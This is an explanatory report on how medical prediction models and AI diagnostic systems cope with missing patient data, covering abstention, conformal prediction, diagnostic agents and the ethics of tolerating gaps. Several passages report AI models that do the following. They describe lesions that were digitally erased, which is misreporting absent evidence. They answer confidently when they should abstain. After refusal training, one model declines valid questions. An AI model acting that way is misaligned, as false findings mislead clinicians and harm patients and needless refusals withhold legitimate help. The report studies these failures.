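Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of overconfidence in conversation but the highest on the exam questions, although the exam differences among the three larger models were within the margin of error. A model's ability to cope with missing information in one format may therefore be a poor predictor of its ability in another.

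### Results for the newest models

Some newer models are better at noticing missing information in ordinary tasks. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.8% on Anthropic's test of requests that refer to missing context, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a model that fills in routine gaps from context and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. The announcement includes no medical results, and Anthropic's test was not specific to medicine.

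Medical tests from October and November 2026 are less encouraging. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 model configurations that had to choose an answer without writing out any reasoning, including the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B and a commercial model called Jev, which scores a list of possible decisions directly. When the researchers replaced the correct option with "none of the above" in 2,382 clinical questions, accuracy fell for 21 of the 23. Gemma 4 dropped from 82% to 66%, and it chose "none of the above" for only 70% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

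A separate test kept the correct answer and added an option to abstain. Gemma 4 chose to abstain on 4% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest was only 0.6 percentage points above its original overall score. Both tests changed the answer options but not the patient's details. Models that can reason before answering might do better.

*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) covers the most recent image models. The researchers digitally removed lesions from medical images and checked whether the models still reported them.

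| Model | Found the lesion in the original image | Reported it after its removal | Reported one in an image without lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 41% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86% | 52% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86% | 54% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 59% | 28% |

In this test, unlike Asadi and colleagues', the models received an image that lacked only the evidence for the diagnosis. All four reported lesions far more often in the edited images than in images without lesions. Traces of the editing or other signs of disease around the lesion could explain part of that difference. MedScope-4B, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on altered images, reported only 10% of the erased lesions and still found 85% of the real ones. Its training included the kind of change used in the test, so it may do less well with other kinds of missing evidence.

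Training can also teach a model to decline when it has no usable image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, this training eliminated mirages when the image was blank, but some remained when the model received the wrong scan of the right type, such as another patient's chest X-ray. The trained model also refused to answer some questions that came with valid images.

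## Warning, refusing or asking for the missing information

When a record is incomplete, software can widen the stated uncertainty or return no prediction, rather than return a single probability as if nothing were missing. Developers can also train a model to rely less on values that are often missing, or have it request the value it needs. Requests for another test place the largest burden on a clinic, and warnings the smallest.

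### Prediction sets that grow when data are missing

A prediction set is a list of diagnoses that should contain the right one with a stated probability, such as 90%. For a numerical outcome, the equivalent is an interval. Conformal prediction is a way to build such sets from almost any model. Developers set aside some calibration patients, whose diagnoses they know but whose records they did not use to train the model. For each of these patients they calculate

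score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis

With 99 calibration patients, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If the cut-off is 0.85, a new patient's set contains every diagnosis with a predicted probability of at least 15%. A patient with probabilities of 70% for pneumonia, 20% for heart failure and 10% for a blood clot in the lung would get a set containing pneumonia and heart failure. As long as new patients resemble the calibration patients, the sets contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are poor. Statisticians call this share the coverage.

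Zaffran and colleagues proved in 2023 that the guarantee still holds when data are missing, whatever the cause of the gaps and for almost any way of filling them. New patients must still resemble the calibration patients, including in which data they lack. But the guarantee applies only to the average across all patients. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients have complete records and 200 lack a scan. The sets might contain the right diagnosis for 784 of the 800 and 116 of the 200. Overall coverage is then the promised 90%, but it is 98% for patients with complete records and 58% for those without a scan. This can happen because most calibration patients have complete records. A model that receives an average value in place of the scan may also strongly favour one diagnosis, which keeps the set short.

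Average coverage can hide a similar failure when a disease is rare. If 5% of patients have the disease, giving every patient a prediction set that contains only "no disease" achieves 95% coverage but misses everyone who is ill.

Many observation patterns are too rare for developers to calculate a separate cut-off for each one. At the 90% level, a pattern needs at least nine calibration patients to give a usable cut-off. Zaffran and colleagues proposed hiding data in the calibration records instead. When a new patient lacks a scan, the software hides the calibration patients' scans, fills in the gaps as it did for the new patient and recalculates the calibration patients' scores. The model does worse without the scans, so the cut-off rises and the prediction sets grow.

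This repair is guaranteed only if the gaps are unrelated to the patients' data and diagnoses. Hiding scans tests the model on patients who were scanned, who may differ from patients whose doctors saw no reason for a scan. In their 2024 paper, Zaffran and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the cause of the gaps, no method can guarantee coverage for every pattern of missing data and still give informative sets. NITROGEN's uncertainty rule, which also responds to missing types of data, offers no coverage guarantee.

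With warnings, every patient still gets a score, and the warnings themselves cause no delay. But they leave the doctor to deal with the uncertainty, and the doctor may order more tests to narrow a long list of possible diagnoses. A prediction set that contains both "disease" and "no disease" is effectively a refusal to predict, and it doesn't identify which missing result would narrow it.

### Refusing to predict

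Abstention rules usually depend on how confident the model is. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, give the standard form, in which the software returns a prediction for record x only if

v(x) ≥ τ

where v(x) is the confidence and τ is a threshold that the developers choose. Two numbers then describe the result, the share of patients who get a prediction and the error rate among them. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 patients. If it abstains on 200 patients, and 60 of the errors were among them, it scores 80% of patients and its error rate falls from 10% to 5%. The 200 patients left over are harder to diagnose than average, and a doctor has to assess them without the model's help.

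A rule like this can overlook important missing data. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with a 13% risk and one missing test, the model gives each patient an 87% probability of being healthy. A threshold of 80% would accept every prediction, even though the test would change the treatment of a quarter of the patients.

Lenders and colleagues also cite research in which abstention improved overall accuracy but harmed some demographic groups. Missing data could produce this effect. If software enters a normal value for every test a patient never had, the model will confidently predict low risk for people with little access to care, and the abstention rule will not withhold those predictions.

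A stricter rule is to require certain inputs. PREDICT v3, a British tool that estimates survival after breast cancer surgery, gives no estimate without them. In *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models*, Pilgram, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared it with models that accept missing values. They took the records of 7,563 postmenopausal women from a hormone treatment trial and split them at random ten times, each time keeping 1,514 women for validation. PREDICT gave no estimate for 361 to 391 of these women (23.8 to 25.8%). Missing tumour grade, a measure of how abnormal the cancer cells look, probably explains most of the refusals, since the published counts imply that about 22% of all the women in the trial had no grade recorded.

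The calibration error in the table is the average difference, in percentage points, between predicted and observed survival after five years.

| Model | AUROC, women PREDICT could score | AUROC, women it could not | Calibration error, women it could score | Calibration error, women it could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREDICT v3 | 0.738 | No estimate | 4.2 | No estimate |
| PREDICT v3 refitted to the trial | 0.799 | No estimate | 0.5 | No estimate |
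| Random survival forest | 0.763 | 0.726 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| XGBoost | 0.802 | 0.745 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Weighted combination of the last three | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

All three models that accept missing values did worse on the women whom PREDICT could not score. Pilgram and colleagues call the differences very small and the forest's calibration still good. But only 2.5% of the women in the trial died of breast cancer during the study period, so an average error of 1.4 percentage points is large compared with the risk. The researchers' limit for good calibration, 3 points, is higher than the share of women who died.

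The AUROCs for the unscored women are also uncertain. If these women died at the same rate as the others, each validation group included only about nine deaths among them. The middle half of XGBoost's ten AUROCs ranged from 0.628 to 0.825.

Even so, the comparison does not show that refusal was the better policy. The original PREDICT was poorly suited even to the women with complete records, and its predictions for them were less well calibrated than the forest's predictions for the women to whom PREDICT gave no estimate. Refitting PREDICT corrected most of its calibration error but still left a quarter of the women without an estimate.

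A clinic would probably leave fewer patients unscored, because doctors can look up a missing tumour grade, whereas researchers using trial records from the 2000s often cannot. Pilgram and colleagues make a similar point but add that clinicians who are unsure of a value may rely on an assumption. PREDICT's estimates changed substantially when the researchers varied their assumptions about inputs that the trial had not collected. If a field is mandatory, clinicians may therefore enter a guess where they would otherwise have left a blank, and nobody can later identify it as a guess.

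### Allowing only some gaps

NILS, a Swedish web tool, estimates the probability that a breast cancer has not spread to the lymph nodes in the armpit, so that some women can avoid surgery to check. It requires six of its ten inputs, including age and tumour size, according to *The implementation of NILS* (Dihge, Bendahl and colleagues, 2023). The four optional inputs are vascular invasion (cancer cells in blood or lymph vessels), two hormone receptors, and Ki67, a marker of how fast the cells divide.

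If vascular invasion is missing, a separate network estimates it from the other inputs. If either of the two hormone receptor results or Ki67 is missing, NILS switches to a network that uses none of the three and has its own cut-off for healthy nodes. The prediction for a woman who lacks only Ki67 therefore also ignores her two receptor results. Dropping all three inputs appears to reduce performance only slightly, as the AUROC was 0.735 with them and 0.718 without them.

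Dihge and colleagues chose the cut-offs so that NILS would miss at most 10% of women whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, about the same rate they accept for the surgery itself. Of their 800 patients, 205 could have avoided surgery, but 28 of those 205 had cancer in their lymph nodes. These figures come from cross-validation in a single Swedish cohort, with no separate test group.

A recorded value is not always better than an estimated one. The researchers cite a study in which needle biopsies missed about 30% of vascular invasion, so "absent" in a record may be wrong. Mandatory inputs protect patients only if the software enforces them. When the team checked the website with 100 test patients, two had no information on whether they had several tumours, a mandatory input, and both results were incorrect.

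Software leaves even fewer patients unscored if it refuses only when the missing values could change the answer. The system in *Early detection of mild cognitive impairment through neuropsychological tests in population screenings* (Gómez-Valadés, Martínez-Tomás and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this. It combines 11 decision trees, each of which votes for or against impairment, and classifies a patient as impaired if at least two trees vote for impairment. Each tree uses only the tests on the patient's path through it, so missing results from other tests don't affect its vote. If a test on that path is missing, the tree casts no vote.

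Partial votes can settle the result in the same way as the partial clinical scores in Watanabe and colleagues' benchmark.

| Votes for impairment | Trees without a vote | Possible total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 to 5 | Impaired |
| 1 | 3 | 1 to 4 | Cannot tell |
| 0 | 3 | 0 to 3 | Cannot tell |
| 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 | Not impaired |

Gómez-Valadés and colleagues treat a partial result as conclusive only when it is positive, but the negative result in the last row is equally certain. Because the threshold is low, two votes can establish impairment, while a negative result needs votes from at least ten trees. Incomplete records will therefore tend to produce either a positive result or none, and both lead to more assessment.

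The software does not apply this logic. Its rule language cannot add up the votes until every tree has voted, so staff have to count partial votes by hand. Of 354 new cases, 340 got an automatic result. Nine of the other 14 had no test results, and five had gaps that kept at least one tree from voting.

A conclusive vote means only that the missing tests would not change the system's output, which can still be wrong. In testing, the system detected 90% of people with impairment, but about a third of the people it flagged had no impairment.

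### Training a model to avoid missing values

The cognitive system tolerates some gaps by luck, because its trees happen not to need the missing test. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, made this a goal of training. Their method chooses the model h that minimizes

E[L(Y, h(X))] + α ρ(h)

The first term is the usual prediction error. In the second, ρ(h) is the share of patients for whom the model has to use at least one missing value, even if that value has been filled in. The developers choose α, which sets how heavily training penalizes this reliance.

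The researchers illustrate the idea with two trees for diagnosing cognitive impairment. The ordinary tree begins with the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, measured by MRI. That measurement is missing for 77% of patients, so ρ is 0.77. The alternative tree begins with a short cognitive test and uses the MRI result only for patients with low scores, who have all had a scan. Its ρ is 0, and its AUROC is 0.73, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary tree.

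Suppose the two trees have prediction errors of 0.50 and 0.51 (invented figures). With α at 0.1, the totals are 0.50 + 0.077 = 0.577 and 0.51 + 0 = 0.51, so training selects the second tree. With α at 0.01, the totals are 0.5077 and 0.51, so training selects the first tree.

For linear models, the method penalizes each predictor's weight according to how often that predictor is missing, so training tends to drop predictors with many gaps. The next table shows results for predicting a change in diagnosis among 1,337 people with suspected dementia.

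| Type of model | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, with penalty | Patients relying on a missing value, ordinary | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.727 | 0.741 | 11.7% | 0.1% |
| Random forest | 0.750 | 0.780 | 66.1% | 3.2% |
| Boosted trees | 0.790 | 0.785 | 60.9% | 1.6% |
| Linear model | 0.720 | 0.684 | 64.1% | 11.8% |

The linear model lost the most accuracy because it cannot use a scan for some patients and ignore it for others. But in a survey dataset for predicting high blood pressure, the penalty cut the share of people for whom a linear model relied on missing values from 100% to 0.4%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.851 to 0.845. That dataset contained several blood pressure readings from different equipment, so the model could often do without the missing ones. The researchers chose the α that gave the lowest reliance among models with at least 95% of the best AUROC.

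The method works best when doctors follow a consistent order, such as a cognitive test first and a scan only after a poor result. If values are missing completely at random, training cannot keep the model from relying on them unless it stops using the predictor. For example, if a model uses a test result for 80% of patients and that result is missing at random for 30%, the model will rely on a missing value for at least 24% of patients. Stempfle and colleagues acknowledge that indicators for missing values may do better when absence is informative, and that their models can fail if doctors change which tests they order.

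This design gives every patient a score and adds no tests or delay. One drawback is that the model may ignore a useful result from patients who did have the test. Another is that the design removes a prompt to complete the record. A ρ of 0 means that the prediction did not depend on the missing scan, but it does not show whether a doctor should have ordered one.

### Choosing which test to ask for

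Software that asks for more information has to decide what is worth asking for. Storlie and colleagues' hospital alert system ranked missing values by how much they contributed to the uncertainty about a patient's risk. Decision theory adds the consequences for treatment and the cost of finding out:

Value of a test = expected benefit of the best decision after the result − benefit of the best decision now − cost of the test

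Take the 13% patients again, a quarter of whom would test positive and have a 40% risk. At the 20% treatment threshold, treating an ill patient is worth 4 units if an unnecessary treatment costs 1. Without the test, the best decision is to treat nobody, with a benefit of 0. With it, doctors treat the quarter who test positive, and the average benefit per patient is

0.25 × (0.40 × 4 − 0.60 × 1) = 0.25

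If the test's price, discomfort and delay together amount to a loss of 0.10, the test has a net benefit of 0.15 per patient. If the loss is above 0.25, doctors should not order the test.

By comparison, half of the patients would fail a second test. Those who fail have an 18% risk and the others 8%. The result changes every patient's estimated risk, but nobody crosses the 20% threshold, so even at a cost of 0.02 the test has a value of −0.02. A rule that evaluates only the next test would never select it. That could be a mistake, because a third test might raise some of the 18% patients above the threshold. Considering every possible sequence solves this in principle, but 10 tests can be run in more than 3.6 million different orders.

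The calculation also requires an estimate of how often untested people would test positive, but records contain results only for people whom doctors chose to test. If just 5% of the untested patients would test positive, with the same 40% risk, the benefit falls to 0.05. The test is then not worth doing, although it would appear worthwhile based on data from tested patients.

### Diagnostic agents that ask questions

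A language model can request information that no developer put on a list. But the tests in the previous section showed that these models often answer when they should abstain, so developers have built systems around them to manage their requests for information. The best-known is Microsoft's MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator), introduced in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). A peer-reviewed paper followed in *Science* on October 22, 2026.

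*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes a Microsoft benchmark based on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or AI system starts with a short summary and has to ask for everything else. A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. The benchmark records the final diagnosis and the estimated cost of the visits and tests.

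MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes their roles. One ranks the three most likely diagnoses and revises the list after each finding. Another picks up to three tests per round, preferring those that would distinguish between the leading diagnoses. A third looks for evidence against the group's current view. The remaining two watch the cost and check the work.

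The article describes a patient with falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own ordered several tests for nerve disorders and ended with an explanation that combined many factors. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to the patient's stomach bypass and lack of fruit. It then asked for a cheap vitamin C test, whose result nobody had supplied, and diagnosed scurvy.

The system correctly diagnosed 83% of the journal cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors scored 47%. A version designed to save money scored 81% on the journal cases at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems. In the 2025 paper, the panel arrangement raised the accuracy of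 language models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points, so the system's success comes partly from how it asks for information as well as from the underlying model.

The system's better accuracy at a lower cost suggests that it can ask for missing information without testing everyone for everything. But EconoTimes points out that the costs were calculated within the benchmark, not taken from hospital spending, and that the system was compared with individual doctors, not specialist teams. The journal cases were also all puzzling enough to publish, so they cannot show how many unnecessary tests the system would order for people with minor complaints.

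Missing information is also easier to obtain in the simulation than in a hospital. The gatekeeper answers at once, whereas a real test result may take hours or days, and a real patient may forget, misunderstand or decline to answer. If the system requests a test that the original doctors never ran, the case contains no true result, so the gatekeeper has to withhold an answer or make one up, and an invented result could influence the diagnosis.

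A related problem is that a language model playing a patient can contradict itself or the record. The supplement to the June 2026 *Nature* paper on MIRA, another diagnostic agent, includes an exploratory analysis of its simulated patient's coherence (Kather is the corresponding author). A fair test requires coherent answers, but coherence does not make a simulated patient as vague or reluctant as a real one.

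Microsoft plans to study MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers will test how well it sorts patients in emergency waiting rooms by urgency and compare its assessments with those doctors make independently, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). In a waiting room, each extra question takes time when a patient may need urgent treatment, and the benchmark's price list does not account for that time.

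## Whether tolerance of missing data is an ethical hazard

Waiting for every missing result can delay treatment, but a clinic that relies on a prediction instead may never order a test the patient needed. The ethical objection to tolerating missing data is that it makes skipped tests more likely and harder to notice. This objection has four premises, which need different kinds of support.

| Premise | Kind | What would support it |
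|---|---|---|
| The model returns a prediction even when predictors are missing | Technical | Running the model on incomplete records |
| Users cannot see what the prediction lacks | Partly technical, partly about behaviour | Examining the display and finding out what users notice |
| A prediction makes doctors less likely to complete the assessment | About behaviour | A trial comparing doctors with and without the prediction |
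| Patients bear the errors, and nobody should impose that risk on them without their knowledge | Moral | An argument about fairness and consent |

Many models can make predictions from incomplete records, and developers often present this as an advantage. For example, *Explainable machine learning model for predicting cesarean section following induction of labor* describes a model whose developers coded missing categories as "unknown" and missing numbers as 99, partly so that it would still work when users entered incomplete information.

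Whether users can see that data are missing depends on the product. A GP who leaves QRISK3's cholesterol field blank knows it is blank, but a colleague who finds the score in the record a year later may not. In Vohra's experiment, the diagnosis field could contain "melanoma" while only the reasoning field mentioned that there was no photograph. Listing the missing predictors beside each result would solve this problem for users who read the list.

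The claim about doctors' behaviour has the least evidence, since none of the studies described above measured that behaviour directly. The moral premise does not depend on such a measurement, but it matters little if predictions don't change what doctors do. It matters more because people with less access to care tend to have less complete records. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) warned that models that ignore why data are missing could make harmful predictions.

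Few ethicists or legal scholars have written about missing data directly. Most discuss bias, opacity, consent and liability in medical AI generally, so their arguments have to be extended to cover missing data. Starke, De Clercq and colleagues (2020), in *Computing schizophrenia*, analyse psychiatric models using four principles from the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. Critics of tolerance appeal to the last three, because a hidden gap in a record can cause a missed diagnosis, keep patients from making an informed choice and affect some groups more than others. Defenders appeal mainly to the good an early estimate can do.

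### The case for giving an estimate

Doctors have always made decisions with partial information. *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning* (2024), a survey of 55 clinicians, found that they prioritize the data they have and medical intuition when values are missing. Requiring models to answer only from complete records would hold software to a standard that doctors do not meet. Because a poor scan can also mislead a radiologist, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, which introduced the CONSORT-AI checklist for randomized trials, recommends that researchers report missing and poor-quality data for the control group as well as for the AI.

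When a model refuses to predict from an incomplete record, the doctor still has to decide what to do, using the same record and no estimate. According to *Methodological issues of the electronic health records' use*, most existing prediction models cannot estimate risk when predictors are missing, which delays their adoption and may keep doctors from following guidelines. PREDICT v3, for instance, gave no survival estimate for about a quarter of the women in Pilgram and colleagues' trial data.

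Completing the record can also harm patients. A CT scan exposes the patient to radiation, a spinal-fluid test requires a needle in the back, and a false alarm from either can lead to riskier procedures. Money spent on a test that would not change anyone's treatment cannot be spent on other patients.

A calibrated estimate based on a short record may be better than a doctor's impression of that record. Starke and colleagues argue that rejecting machine learning in psychiatry outright would be wrong, given its potential benefits, but they want evidence that each tool improves care.

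This last argument needs the estimate to be calibrated for patients with incomplete records, which can be hard to establish because doctors may never find out whether those patients were ill. Suppose 1,000 people have the same incomplete record. Doctors eventually establish the diagnosis for 700 of them, 35 of whom (5%) have the disease, and lose track of the other 300. Without an assumption about those 300, all that anyone can conclude is that

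35/1,000 ≤ rate of disease ≤ (35 + 300)/1,000

Across all 1,000 patients, the rate could be anywhere from 3.5% to 33.5%, depending on what happened to the 300 whom doctors lost track of. A model that predicts 5% for this group would look calibrated in the 700 known cases but could be far too low overall. Studying ten times as many patients would not narrow the range if doctors lost track of the same proportion. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes an approach to this kind of problem that starts from what the data show without any assumption about the missing part. It argues that current machine-learning systems will do no better than people at finding credible assumptions that would support stronger conclusions. A hospital that claims its model is calibrated for such patients therefore needs to trace the missing ones or defend an assumption about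 them.

### How many skipped assessments would cancel the benefit

An invented example shows how much depends on doctors' behaviour. A hundred people have a disease, and their records are incomplete when they first see a doctor. Doctors find 90% of the cases if they complete the assessment. If they don't, they find 40% without a prediction and 60% with one.

| Policy | Assessments completed | Cases found by complete assessments | Cases found without them | Total found |
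|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 70 | 63 | 12 | 75 |
| Model answers, doctors' habits stay the same | 70 | 63 | 18 | 81 |
| Model answers, doctors complete fewer assessments | 50 | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Model answers, doctors complete far fewer | 30 | 27 | 42 | 69 |

The tolerant model finds more cases overall as long as the number of completed assessments stays above 50. People who agree about everything else will therefore regard tolerance as a benefit if they expect the number to stay above 50, and as a hazard if they expect it to fall below that. The example leaves out false alarms and the cost of tests, both of which would change this threshold.

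A change can also matter morally when the total number of diagnoses stays the same. When completed assessments fall from 70 to 50, the 20 patients who lose theirs go from 18 diagnoses to 12, while the 30 who would never have had a complete assessment go from 12 to 18. Six people who would have been diagnosed are now missed, and six others are found. Anyone who counts only the total will be indifferent, but a doctor who believes that each patient is owed a proper assessment will object on behalf of the first six, whom the clinic could have diagnosed with its usual care. The change may still reduce an existing inequality if the 30 are mostly people who struggle to get appointments and the model is as accurate for them as for everyone else, though the evidence on unequal records makes equal accuracy doubtful.

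### Undisclosed gaps and untested patterns

A middle position holds that tolerating missing data is acceptable in itself, but that it is hazardous to hide the gaps from people who rely on a prediction, or to use a model on patterns of missing data on which nobody has tested it.

The caesarean model illustrates the problem of untested patterns of missing data. In its development data, the predictors with gaps were missing less than 3% of their values. Such data can show how the model performs when an occasional answer is unknown, but they include few if any women with half of the answers unknown. The software would still return a probability for such a woman. A midwife could see the many blank fields but could not tell that the developers had hardly any comparable patients.

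Under this position, developers would have to publish their software's accuracy and calibration for the patterns of missing data it accepts, and block or flag records with any other pattern. Missing data alone would not count against a model, so critics would have to identify a gap that is hidden or untested.

Disclosing missing data does not fully answer the worry about behaviour, because it does not ensure that anyone collects the data. A doctor who reads "cholesterol missing, average used" may conclude that the software has solved the problem and that no blood test is necessary. Results from testing the software also go out of date if doctors change what they measure, as Groenwold warned in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*.

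### An emergency

In an emergency, staff cannot wait for a complete record. Software that needs laboratory results before it can make a prediction is useless in the minutes when a warning might help most. Staff also keep taking measurements, so software that recalculates soon replaces an early prediction from three readings with one from ten. A high predicted risk is unlikely to cut the assessment short, because it usually leads to more tests.

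A low predicted risk is more dangerous than a high one because clinicians may send the patient home. In the Leicester children's records, Suzen and colleagues found more missing measurements than expected when a nurse's quick first judgments were normal. A model that used only those judgments would usually match the nurse's assessment. If a child looked well but had low oxygen saturation, the parents would receive two reassuring assessments, both based on the nurse's first judgments.

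A hospital could therefore let the model raise an alarm from any record, but require a pulse, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen saturation before the software displayed a low risk. The alarms would still have to be informative, which BEACON's first-hour alarms in Bern were not.

### Screening from existing records

A health service can run a model on everyone's GP record to decide whom to invite for a check. Most of these people are not being assessed when the model scores them, so the prediction doesn't replace an assessment. Without the model, the service might invite people by age alone or wait until they have symptoms. Tolerating missing data is also almost unavoidable here because routine records are so incomplete.

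The objection about visibility is much stronger in this case. Someone whom the model scores as low risk receives no letter, so they never learn that they were scored or that the score was based on an incomplete record. No doctor looks at the result either, and there is no consultation in which the person could supply missing information, such as a father's early death.

Screening software could reduce this risk by adding a third group, "cannot tell", to "invite" and "do not invite". In the earlier example, the 60-year-old man without a cholesterol result would not be invited if the software used the average for men, because his predicted risk would be just below the threshold for statins. Other plausible cholesterol values put him well above it. If the software classed him as "cannot tell", the health service would have a reason to offer him a blood test. With records this incomplete, that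 group could be very large, and the service might have to start with the people whose missing results were most likely to change the decision.

### Psychiatric and dementia assessments

Software can detect a missing blood pressure because it has a field for one, but a psychiatric interview has no equivalent fields. Barron (2021), in *The ethical challenges of machine learning in psychiatry*, describes the interview as the psychiatrist's procedure for gathering data and points out that nobody has defined it the way medicine defines vital signs. Two clinicians can interview the same patient, examine different things and recommend different treatments. Without an agreed list of what a complete interview contains, software cannot detect that a clinician didn't ask about hearing voices or a recent bereavement.

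Starke and colleagues discuss a hypothetical case in which a partial input settles a diagnosis. Patient D has mild psychotic symptoms and a markedly depressed mood. Her psychiatrist diagnoses schizophrenia but also considers depression, and orders an MRI to rule out a growth in the brain. An algorithm analyses the scan and gives a 70% probability of schizophrenia. The psychiatrist takes this as confirmation and starts drug treatment.

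This can be read as a case of missing data, though Starke and colleagues do not present it as one. The algorithm received only the scan, so the 70% does not reflect the low mood, insomnia and headache that had made the psychiatrist consider other explanations. Starke and colleagues suggest that timing matters, and ask whether doctors should commit to a diagnosis before they see the algorithm's. That order would also make it harder for the prediction to replace the interview.

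Tolerance of missing data could also make care fairer. Some patients cannot have an MRI because they are claustrophobic or no scanner is available. If psychiatric care came to depend on a model that required a scan, these patients would be treated unequally. A model that could work without a scan would serve them better, if its developers had tested it on such patients.

Psychiatry and dementia care also differ from the other two cases because the assessment is part of the treatment. During the interview the patient can be heard, relatives describe what they have noticed, and the clinician learns whether the patient is safe at home. Putica, Khanna and colleagues, whose *Ethical decision-making for AI in mental health* draws on 83 studies, warn of outputs that override patients' lived experience and of damage to the relationship between patient and clinician. A correct prediction could still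 cause this kind of harm if it shortened the interview, so the objection to tolerating missing data doesn't depend on prediction errors here.

In Xue and colleagues' proposal for dementia, a GP gets a first probability from a few observations and a memory clinic revises it later. This avoids the hazard as long as the clinic visit takes place. Where waiting lists are long, an early estimate could help the most urgent patients get seen sooner, but it would do harm if managers used a low probability to turn people away.

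### Consent and explanation

According to Starke and colleagues, respect for autonomy requires doctors to explain a planned procedure in terms patients can understand and to ask for their consent. They doubt that this is straightforward with machine learning, because the doctor may not understand the algorithm either. They also cite the legal scholar Glenn Cohen and colleagues, who wrote in 2014 that the law did not require consent for the use of predictive analytics. Explaining the algorithm could harm some psychiatric patients, such as people with paranoid symptoms, who might find the discussion distressing. Putica and colleagues add that a patient's capacity to consent can fluctuate, so clinics need points at which to check it and a plan for when someone else must decide.

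A doctor may be unable to explain how a neural network turned 40 measurements into a probability, but can tell the patient that the network had no scan and that a scan might change the plan. The patient can then choose between acting now and waiting for the test. A patient who is told only that their risk is 8% cannot make that choice. Few people would want to hear about every blank field, so the doctor could mention only those that might affect the decision.

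Software that explains its predictions can mislead patients if it presents estimates as measurements. For example, it might list "normal cholesterol" among the reasons for a low risk when the patient's cholesterol was never measured and an average was used instead. The patient would then have a false belief about their health as well as an uncertain prediction. To prevent this, developers would need to mark every estimated value in the explanation.

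In an emergency, doctors can't discuss missing data with an unconscious patient, and they treat without consent when delay would be dangerous. They can explain afterwards what was missing. In screening, most people never speak to anyone about their score, so the health service would have to explain in advance, in general terms, that some scores are based on incomplete records.

The European Union's AI Act includes a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI. The right covers emergency triage systems but not diagnostic software in general. The explanation must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the Act does not specifically mention missing inputs.

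### Who answers for a missed diagnosis

Starke and colleagues favour shared responsibility and borrow an analogy from the cardiologist Eric Topol. The doctor is like the driver of a partly automated car, who lets the car do some of the driving but keeps checking it and can overrule it. The analogy holds for missing data only if the doctor can see that data are missing. If the software fills in an average and displays a normal-looking score, even an attentive doctor has no sign that a value was missing.

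Responsibility could instead depend on what each party controls. The developer decides how the model handles missing values, which patterns of missing data to test and what the screen displays, so the developer is mainly at fault if the model fills in a default value without showing it. A hospital chooses when the model runs and which parts of the record it reads. If it runs a model before any test results exist, against the developer's instructions, it should be responsible for the consequences. A clinician who sees that the troponin result is missing, has time to order the test and sends the patient home anyway is responsible for that decision.

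These roles overlap in real cases. In the QRISK2 fault, the software company TPP made the error, but GPs had relied on the scores and had to reassess the affected patients. The GPs could not have found the fault by examining an individual score, however carefully.

The law may divide responsibility differently. In a 2019 article, *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, the American legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen expected courts to judge doctors by the ordinary standard of care, whether or not they had followed an AI recommendation. On that reasoning, a doctor who should have ordered a test could not use a reassuring prediction as a defence. For developers in the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Courts can consider a product's instructions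 when deciding whether it is defective, so failing to disclose how the software handles missing data could count against its maker. Neither the article nor the directive deals specifically with missing patient data.

### Reporting standards

Research guidelines cover missing inputs in more detail than the law does, but they apply to studies, not to the care of individual patients. Under TRIPOD+AI, the main guideline for papers on prediction models, researchers should report how many values are missing for each predictor, what they assumed about the reasons, and how they handled the gaps (*TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist*, 2024). For deployment, item 27a states that developers should describe what to do when a predictor is unavailable at the moment of use and evaluate any imputation method they propose.

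Item 27a would have required the developers of the caesarean model to discuss blank fields, but it applies only to studies that develop a model. A team that validates someone else's model in a new hospital, where the gaps may be different, does not have to address it. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) presents a tool for scoring how completely papers follow the guideline, but a paper could score highly for fully describing an unsafe method.

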